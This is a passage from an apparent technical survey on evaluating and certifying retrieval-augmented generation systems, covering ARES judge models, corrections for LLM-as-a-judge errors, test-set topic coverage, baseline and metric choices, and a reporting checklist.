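*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies prediction-powered inference to RAG. A language model writes questions and answers from the user's own documents, including deliberately bad ones, and these are used to train three small judge models. One judges whether the retrieved passage is relevant to the question, one whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and one whether the answer is relevant to the question. The judges then score a pipeline's output, and ARES uses at least 150 human-labelled examples to correct for their errors.

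In the main test, the researchers mixed good and bad examples to create nine mock pipelines with success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. They measured how well each method ranked the pipelines using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. With nine pipelines, each pair in the wrong order lowers tau by about 0.06. The figures below are averages over six datasets.

| Method | Human labels | Tau, passage relevance | Tau, answer relevance |
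|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,350 (150 per system) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RAGAS, a set of fixed prompts for GPT-3.5 | None | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 judge, corrected | 300 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| ARES judges, uncorrected | None for a correction | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ARES judges, corrected | 300 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

ARES ranked the systems most accurately, but its correction put less than one additional pair of systems per dataset in the right order. It is unclear why the correction changed the order, but it presumably varied between systems, because subtracting the same amount from all nine scores would not change their ranking.

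A certificate depends on a pipeline's score rather than its rank, so tests of the score's accuracy are more informative than tests of ranking. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran ARES on ten real pipelines, most of them combinations of three retrievers and three language models. The 95% intervals contained the true average more than 95% of the time. Their average width was 7.4 points for passage relevance and 6.1 points for answer relevance.

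The faithfulness test used two datasets of real model outputs with 200 human labels each. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers in a dialogue dataset were faithful, when the true figure was 45.8%. For news summaries, it estimated 83.5% against a true 85.9%. These estimates are close, but little of their accuracy is due to the judges, which labelled only 62.5% of the dialogue answers and 84.0% of the summaries correctly. A rough calculation from these figures gives margins of error of about 9 and 6 points with the judges, compared with 7 and 5 from the human labels alone. The estimates were therefore closer to the true figures than the method could be relied on to produce.

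ARES also uses its human-labelled examples twice, once to decide when to stop training the judges and again to correct them. This breaks the independence requirement, though probably only slightly, because the first use only selects a stopping point. Judges trained on English search questions transferred poorly to very different material, with a tau of only 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on computer code. The models are from 2023, and current judges would probably do better. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 labels instead of human ones, but these worked less well.

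### When a correction goes out of date

A correction of −4 points is specific to one judge and one pipeline. Suppose the pipeline's true accuracy falls from 86% to 70%, so the judge has more wrong answers to pass by mistake. If it still passes 168 of every 172 correct answers and 12 of every 28 wrong ones, it will pass 81% of all answers. Subtracting the old 4 points gives 77%, which is 7 points too high.

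*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that can survive such a change. It comes from epidemiology, where it adjusts the results of imperfect medical tests. Let p be the share of answers the judge passes, q₁ the share of correct answers it passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it fails. The estimated accuracy is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 168/172 and q₀ = 16/28, the formula gives 86% before the change and 70% after it. It assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, not, for instance, on its style or the model that wrote it.

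Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this assumption can fail. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.55 in the example. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, so with a J of 0.1, a one-point error becomes a ten-point error.

On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The interval for the lower figure included zero, so the judge may have been no better than guessing on Gemma 3's answers. On these questions, a comparison that used one calibration for both models ranked the better model lower, with high apparent confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J between the models, correcting with a shared calibration gave results further from the truth than the raw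 judge output. PPI++ stayed close to its stated reliability, but it needs human labels for each model.

The judge can change too, for example when its provider updates the model. Suppose the new version wrongly passes 12% of all answers instead of 6%, while the pipeline stays the same. The pass rate rises from 90% to 96%, and the old correction now gives an accuracy estimate of 92%, so a dashboard would show an improvement even though the pipeline is still only 86% accurate.

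This problem is easy to fix if the team has kept its human-labelled answers. The labels remain valid because the answers have not changed, so the team only has to run the new judge on those answers and recompute the correction. Fiedler notes that some practitioner guides already recommend this. A change to the pipeline takes more work because people have to label a sample of the new answers.

### Letting the judge abstain

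*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung, Brahman and Choi (ICLR 2025), provides a guarantee for the judge itself. A judge model gives a verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise the case goes to another judge. Calibration on human-labelled examples sets the thresholds so that, with high probability, the verdicts agree with people at a target rate. This is a selective-risk guarantee in which the loss is disagreement with a person. The stage-by-stage baseline in *BalanceRAG* adapts this method.

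To bound the true error rate, a team has to add the disagreement that the agreement guarantee allows to the judged error rate. Suppose the judges label 800 of 1,000 answers with a guaranteed agreement of 90%, and they mark 40 of the 800 (5%) as wrong. Up to about 80 of the labels may be mistaken, and all of those could be wrong answers that the judges marked as correct. The true error rate among the 800 could therefore be 15%. At the same judged rate, a team with a 10% target would need agreement of at least 95%. It would also have to add the failure probability of the agreement guarantee to that of its own certificate.

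The other 200 answers need human labels. If the team left them out, its calibration set would contain only answers that are easy to judge, which are probably correct more often than the rest.

### Which queries get labels

Perfect labels still give a misleading error rate if they belong to the wrong queries. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, divide queries into groups by topic and express the resulting bias as

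Σ (test share − true share) × average score,

summed over the groups. If a group is missing from the test set, no number of additional queries from the other groups will remove the bias.

They found such gaps in NFCorpus, a public benchmark for medical search. They sorted its documents into 326 topic clusters and assigned each test query to the cluster of its relevant document. Twenty-six clusters had 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. One cluster, on immune cells, had 122 documents and a single query. Retrieval also tended to be worse in the neglected clusters. Suppose real users ask about these 26 clusters in proportion to their documents, and a system succeeds on 50% of those queries and 80% of the others. Its true success rate is then 74.8%, but it would score 79.7% on the benchmark.

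Klearman and colleagues fill the gaps by having a language model write queries from documents in the neglected clusters. The table shows the original and new test sets for three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Clusters with at least one query | Documents in clusters with five or more queries |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 50.9% → 90.3% | 11% → 53% |
| FiQA (finance) | 60.9% → 100% | 38% → 56% |
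| SciDocs (science) | 89.2% → 99.7% | 48% → 65% |

The formal guarantee of semantic coverage means that the test set includes queries on most topics in the collection. It differs from coverage in the conformal sense and does not bound any error rate. Five queries are also too few to certify a topic. If a system answers all five correctly, the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate for that topic is still 37% at delta = 0.1.

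The method also doesn't show what users will ask. A hospital may hold thousands of documents on immune cells and receive hardly any questions about them. Klearman and colleagues recognise that the true share of questions on each topic is often unknown, and recommend reporting results by topic rather than relying on one average. The choice of shares can reverse a decision. When they repeatedly resampled the NFCorpus queries to compare two embedding models, OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the time with every query weighted equally and 63.3% with every cluster weighted equally.

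For a certificate, the best calibration set is a random sample from the log of real queries, because it comes closest to exchangeability with future queries. A team launching a new system has no log, so a topic-balanced set is a sensible way to find weak spots before users do. In a related approach, *CoverSynth* (2026) has developers declare the intended users and their needs, and assesses the test set within that scope.

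Label error is also a problem for generated queries, because a language model decides which documents are relevant to each one. Klearman and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce bias and that human evaluation would help. Human-made benchmarks contain bad labels too. In NFCorpus, for example, the documents labeled relevant to the query "Arkansas" report research done there but never mention the name. A retriever that misses them is marked wrong, even though nothing in the text would have allowed it to find them.

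## How studies choose baselines and metrics

Even with reliable labels, researchers have to choose what to compare their method with and what to measure. Either choice can change which method looks best.

### What each baseline isolates

A baseline is a reference system that researchers run on the same queries as the new method. A baseline is most informative when it differs from the new method in only one respect, because that respect then explains any difference in the results.

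The table adds more baselines to the earlier comparison between *BalanceRAG*'s method and Bonferroni. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with a 10% target, delta = 0.1 and 500 random splits. The correct-answer column is calculated from the two columns before it. The last row is a hypothetical system that never answers.

| Method | Error rate among answers | Queries answered | Correct answers per 100 queries | Splits within the target |
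|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RAG | 15.2% | 100% | 85 | 0% |
| Self-Route | 13.9% | 100% | 86 | 0% |
| Thresholds without a statistical test | 10.2% | 81.2% | 73 | 40.2% |
| Bonferroni | 7.8% | 51.9% | 48 | 100% |
| BalanceRAG | 8.9% | 71.8% | 65 | 94.2% |
| Full abstention | None | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same uncertainty scores as BalanceRAG but accepts any pair of thresholds whose calibration error is below 10%. Certification therefore yields about eight fewer correct answers per 100 queries but keeps the system within its target in 94% of splits instead of 40%. The Bonferroni row isolates the correction for multiple tests. It uses the same binomial test as BalanceRAG to certify thresholds, so BalanceRAG's 17 extra correct answers come from how it distributes delta.

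Adaptive-RAG and Self-Route choose between the model alone and retrieval, but they never abstain. The abstention floor derived earlier implies that a pipeline with their error rates would have to abstain on at least 4–6% of queries to meet a 10% target. Their 0% in the last column was therefore inevitable and doesn't show how well they choose.

A system that never answers never violates its bound, so a low violation count cannot show that a method is useful. One variant of Fed-SRC, a method for calibrating on several parties' private data, had no bound violations at a privacy level of epsilon = 4, but it also certified nothing in 500 trials.

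A no-retrieval baseline shows what the documents contribute. In tests against planted documents, it also provides a certified accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy, because an attacker cannot influence a model that reads no documents. Xiang and colleagues, whose Mistral-7B results the table uses, list no certified figure for this baseline.

| Task | No retrieval | RobustRAG, best certified figure | RobustRAG, no attack |
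|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA short answers | 8% | 38% | 62–71% |
| Natural Questions | 30% | 29% | 61–62% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 59.4 | 51.2 | 63.4–71.2 |

On current events, RobustRAG guarantees far higher accuracy than the no-retrieval baseline. On the other two tasks, switching retrieval off gives about the same worst-case accuracy or better, but RobustRAG is more accurate when nobody attacks. The result also depends on how well the model answers without retrieval. Llama-2-7B answered only 10% of Natural Questions correctly without retrieval, and RobustRAG certified up to 36% for it.

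Studies use ordinary RAG as a baseline to measure how much a defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. On RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG answered 69% of the short-answer questions correctly and the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 71%, so that version caused no measurable loss. Ordinary RAG has no certified accuracy because no proof covers a prompt that contains all the passages together, though some attacks on it may still fail.

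A threshold tuned on the test data shows how well any threshold could do with a given score. Jenkins and Cardei call theirs an "oracle diagnostic" because nobody could choose it before deployment. The sets it produced were only slightly smaller than those from the calibrated threshold, so a better threshold would hardly help, and much smaller sets would require a better score.

### Why the methods must share scores and data

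Jenkins and Cardei used the same entailment scores for every method they compared. Returning only the top-scoring passage covered 64.5% of the claims that had support, while the calibrated threshold covered 92.1%, so the difference must come from the selection rule. When they replaced the entailment model with a weaker one, the average support set grew from 3.26 passages to 6.71. If researchers used the better model for their own method and the weaker one for a rival, readers could easily mistake the model's effect for an effect of calibration.

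*Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a mistake in its own earlier draft, which changed both the score and the number of responses in one comparison. Fed-SRC almost never certified a threshold using information lift on 300 responses, but always did using a score based on the model's internal signals on 839 responses. The researchers attributed the difference to the larger collection, then withdrew the claim because the second score had also succeeded in every trial on the original 300 responses.

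They also tested seven scores with the same certification method. On RAGTruth question answering, only the internal-signal score led to a certificate. On HaluEval question answering, information lift led to one but the internal-signal score did not. A study that used only one of these datasets would have been overconfident in its ranking of the two scores.

Compared methods must also use the same target and delta, because a method will answer fewer queries at delta = 0.05 than at delta = 0.1.

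### How far published certificates can be compared

The Fed-SRC study discusses C-RAG as closely related work but does not test it, on the grounds that C-RAG certifies a configuration of the whole pipeline, whereas Fed-SRC selects which answers in a stream to release. This is fair because C-RAG has no way to abstain, but it leaves readers without a direct comparison of the two. Most certificates in this field have not been directly compared with each other either.

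| System | What the headline figure describes | Figure | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAG | Upper bound on average text-overlap loss, with Llama-2-7B and five examples | 0.836 | Email subject lines |
| BalanceRAG | Target error rate among answers, with 71.8% of queries answered | 10% | TriviaQA |
| Two-sided evidence sets | Target rate of missed supporting evidence | 10% | VitaminC |
| Fed-SRC, without privacy noise | Target error rate among accepted answers, with 14.0% accepted | 20% | HaluEval |
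| RobustRAG | Share of queries with a proof against one planted passage | 38% | RealtimeQA |

Readers can't rank these systems from the table. C-RAG's 0.836 measures shared words in subject lines, while BalanceRAG's 10% measures wrong answers to trivia questions, so the large gap between them doesn't show that C-RAG is worse.

A fair comparison of C-RAG and BalanceRAG would require running both on the same labelled questions, but *BalanceRAG*'s data allow a rough one. When Llama-3.1-8B retrieves for every TriviaQA question, it gets 14.8% wrong. With about 3,180 calibration questions and delta = 0.1, C-RAG's bound would certify an error rate of about 16% with every query answered. BalanceRAG certifies 10% but answers only 72% of the queries. A team could choose between them by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the cost of passing a query to staff.

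### Validity, tightness and usefulness

A certificate is valid if its bound holds at least as often as stated, and tight if that bound is close to the true risk. A study needs metrics for both properties and for the usefulness of the output, which neither property guarantees.

| Metric | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often the bound fails over repeated calibrations | Validity | A method that certifies nothing can score perfectly |
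| Gap between the bound and the observed risk | Tightness | The observed risk is noisy on a small test set |
| Set size | How much a reader has to check | An average can hide empty sets and very large ones |
| Acceptance rate | How many queries get an answer | It may leave out runs that certified nothing |
| Correct answers returned | Useful output | It ignores the wrong answers returned with them |
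| Clean accuracy | Performance without an attack | It says nothing about planted documents |
| Certified accuracy | Share of test queries with a proof | It may come from very few queries |
| Cost | Computing, time and labels | It may leave out the work of computing scores |

Fed-SRC illustrates the acceptance-rate problem. With information lift at epsilon = 4 and a 30% target, the average acceptance rate was 26.3%, but this average covers only the two trials out of 200 that produced a certificate. Counting the other 198 as zero lowers the average to about 0.3%. The researchers warn readers about this.

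Acceptance can also rise while the number of correct answers falls. In *BalanceRAG*'s tests on Natural Questions, the stage-by-stage method returned 747 correct answers with Llama-3.1-8B at a 19% target and 730 at a 23% target. The looser target presumably let the system return more answers from the model alone, including some that retrieval would have corrected.

The compute figures in that study exclude the uncertainty scores, and including them changes the comparison considerably. An always-retrieve system with the same kind of score generates 21 answers per query, while BalanceRAG with Llama-3.1-8B generates about 30 at a 15% target. Only about nine of those 30 need the longer prompt with documents, so BalanceRAG could still use less compute, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

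### Checking a guarantee over repeated splits

Many studies average the test error over random splits and report that the average is below alpha. This is the right check for conformal risk control, which bounds only the average error, but not for a guarantee that may fail with probability up to delta.

Suppose a team repeats its calibration 100 times with a 10% target error rate and delta = 0.1. The chosen threshold has a true error rate of 8% in 80 runs and 15% in the other 20. The average of 9.4% is below the target, but 20% of the certificates are false, twice the rate delta allows. The third row of *BalanceRAG*'s table is a real example, with an average error of 10.2%, barely above the target, but a missed target in about 60% of splits.

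A team has to repeat the calibration enough times to estimate how often it fails. If the true failure probability is 10%, 100 independent calibrations will usually produce between 5 and 16 failures, so a study that finds 14 has not shown that the method is invalid.

Random splits of one dataset are also an imperfect test, because the test half is only a sample. With 2,300 accepted answers and a true error rate of 9.5%, the observed rate will exceed 10% about one time in five, even though the certificate is correct. The halves also depend on each other. If more of the easy questions fall in the calibration half, the threshold will be too lenient and the test half unusually hard. Both effects tend to make a valid method look worse, so *BalanceRAG*'s failure rate of 5.8% is reassuring. However, all 500 splits reuse the same 6,365 questions, so they provide less evidence than 500 fresh datasets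 would.

The Fed-SRC study avoids the noise of estimating risk on a test half by treating a fixed pool of labelled answers as the whole population. In each trial, the researchers draw calibration examples from the pool with replacement, then compute the true risk over every answer in the pool. They found no violations in 500 trials per setting, which puts the failure probability below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. The method allows a failure probability of 5%, so its bounds are probably looser than necessary. The check can detect an invalid method, because the methods described earlier that ignore the privacy noise failed it.

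The researchers used 320 held-out HaluEval answers to see how the certified thresholds performed on new questions. In the trials without privacy noise, the thresholds accepted about 45 of these answers on average, of which about five were wrong. The observed error rate was 10.5%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 24.1%. This is consistent with the 20% target, but there were too few answers to confirm it.

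### Empty answers that count as factual

If the claim filter in the earlier washing-machine example had a threshold of 0.95, it would delete all five claims, because the highest score was 0.93. The customer would receive a blank reply, which counts as factual under the convention mentioned earlier.

Chen and colleagues propose two metrics that expose the problem. The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous factuality is the share of those outputs in which every claim is true. If N is the non-empty rate and F is the non-vacuous factuality, the usual factuality figure equals

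(1 − N) + N × F.

In a hypothetical test with 100 questions and a 90% factuality target, the filter empties 60 answers. Of the other 40, 31 contain only true claims and nine contain a false one. The usual factuality figure counts empty answers as factual, so it is (60 + 31)/100 = 91%, and the system meets its target. The non-empty rate is 40%, and the non-vacuous factuality is 31/40, or 77.5%, so nearly one in four answers that contain text includes a false claim.

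A system could meet the 90% guarantee even if every output with text contained a false claim, as long as the other 90% of its outputs were empty. Rehman and Yeh's filter, described earlier, met its target largely by returning empty answers.

A team could instead treat an empty answer as an abstention. The error rate among the non-empty answers is then a selective risk, which the team can certify with methods for systems that abstain. A buyer would want to know that a system with nine errors in 40 answers clearly fails a 10% target.

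A non-empty answer can also be useless, as when a customer asks how long a warranty lasts and is told, correctly, that it covers the motor. Chen and colleagues therefore measure sufficient correctness, the share of outputs with enough correct information to recover the answer. They also report a conditional version, limited to questions whose answer was sufficient before filtering.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sufficient before filtering and 50 of those remain sufficient afterwards. Sufficient correctness is 50%, and the conditional figure, which counts only the answers that were sufficient before filtering, is 50/80, or 62.5%. Together, the two figures show that 20 answers were insufficient before filtering and that the filter made another 30 insufficient. The average share of true claims kept, which Chen and colleagues call power, would not show this, because a filter can keep four of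 five true claims and delete the only one that answers the question.

In the tests with a 95% target, the conditional figure was always at least as high as the unconditional one. This is nearly guaranteed, because deleting claims rarely makes an insufficient answer sufficient. The gap was wider for mathematics problems and search queries than for biographies, so more of the failures on those two tasks came from the original answers. A language model judged whether each answer was sufficient, so its errors also affect these figures.

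### A test in which one label dominates

Jenkins and Cardei's system also labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided. To score these labels on VitaminC, they had to exclude the 1,196 test claims with evidence on both sides, because no single label is right for those. Of the remaining 804 claims, 803 were supported and one was refuted, so a program that always answered "supported" would score 99.9%.

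FEVER has a much more even mix, with 479 supported claims, 502 refuted ones and 519 without enough evidence. The table compares verdict accuracy on the two datasets at a 90% coverage target.

| Method | VitaminC | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common label | 99.9% | 34.6% |
| Conformal set for support only | 95.3% | 57.7% |
| Two-sided conformal sets | 87.4% | 80.2% |
| Top-scoring passage only | 82.5% | 80.5% |
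| Fixed 70% cutoff | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The support-only method can never return "refuted", which helps its results on VitaminC but severely hurts them on FEVER. Jenkins and Cardei point out this problem and advise readers to use the FEVER results. On FEVER, the two-sided method is no more accurate than taking the top passage, so its benefit is the evidence it returns.

The 87.4% is an average over five draws of the data. The main draw alone gave 89.8%, about two standard deviations higher, so reporting only that draw would have overstated the result.

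### Certified accuracy on 100 queries

Each of RobustRAG's proofs is exact, but its certified accuracy of 38% on RealtimeQA comes from a sample of 100 queries. The 95% interval for certified accuracy on similar queries runs from about 29% to 48%.

The keyword version's 38% and the decoding version's 37% therefore give no reason to prefer either. In the earlier comparison on Natural Questions, the model without retrieval scored 30% and RobustRAG's best certified figure was 29%, which are also too close to rank with samples this small. Xiang and colleagues used small samples because certification takes a lot of computing. Narrowing the margin of error to three percentage points either way would take about 1,000 queries.

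### Text matching as a measure of correctness

Kang and colleagues certify a text-overlap loss, one minus ROUGE-L. Researchers can compute it without human labels, but it can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "The refund takes ten days", the wrong output "The refund takes two days" shares four of the five words and has a loss of only 0.20. The correct output "Expect your money back within ten days" has a loss of 0.67.

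A certificate on this loss can therefore be valid even if a buyer learns little from it about how many answers are wrong. A team with correctness labels can base the loss on them instead.

Xiang and colleagues count a short answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. If the reference is "Everest", this metric would accept "Mount Fuji, although some sources say Everest" and reject "Sagarmatha", the Nepali name for Everest. RobustRAG's keyword filter makes wrong answers that contain the reference unlikely, but the metric would count any that occurred as correct.

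### Old and small models

Most of these experiments used small or dated models, such as Llama-2-7B in the C-RAG and RobustRAG tests. *BalanceRAG* tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters.

The statistical guarantees do not depend on the model, so they should hold for a properly calibrated current system, but the acceptance rates, set sizes and rankings of methods may not carry over. In *BalanceRAG*, the ranking changes with the model. On TriviaQA with the Llama, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 models, BalanceRAG usually returned more correct answers than always retrieving did. With both Qwen3 models, the newest in the study, always retrieving returned more at every target from 10% to 18%.

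Newer models answer more questions correctly without documents, which strengthens the no-retrieval baseline. A defence that easily beats this baseline with Llama-2 may not beat it with a current model.

Good documents can narrow the differences between models. When Chen and colleagues supplied the reference text for biographies of lesser-known people, the small Qwen3-4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The test assumed perfect retrieval, so the result may not extend to a system that has to find the text itself.

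### A reporting checklist

- Beside every headline figure, state what the certificate bounds, the target level and delta.
- Give all methods the same queries, labels, scores and target, and change one thing at a time.
- Include a no-retrieval baseline, ordinary RAG and the same score with an uncalibrated threshold. Label any threshold tuned on test data.
- If the guarantee has a delta, repeat the calibration and count the failures. If it covers only an average, report the average.
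- Count a run that certifies nothing as zero acceptance.
- Report the share of empty answers and the error rate among the others.
- Give the mix of labels and the score of a program that always gives the most common one.
- Put an interval around every rate measured on a sample of queries, including certified accuracy.
- Include the computation behind the confidence scores in the cost.
- Name the models, and repeat the main comparison on a current one.
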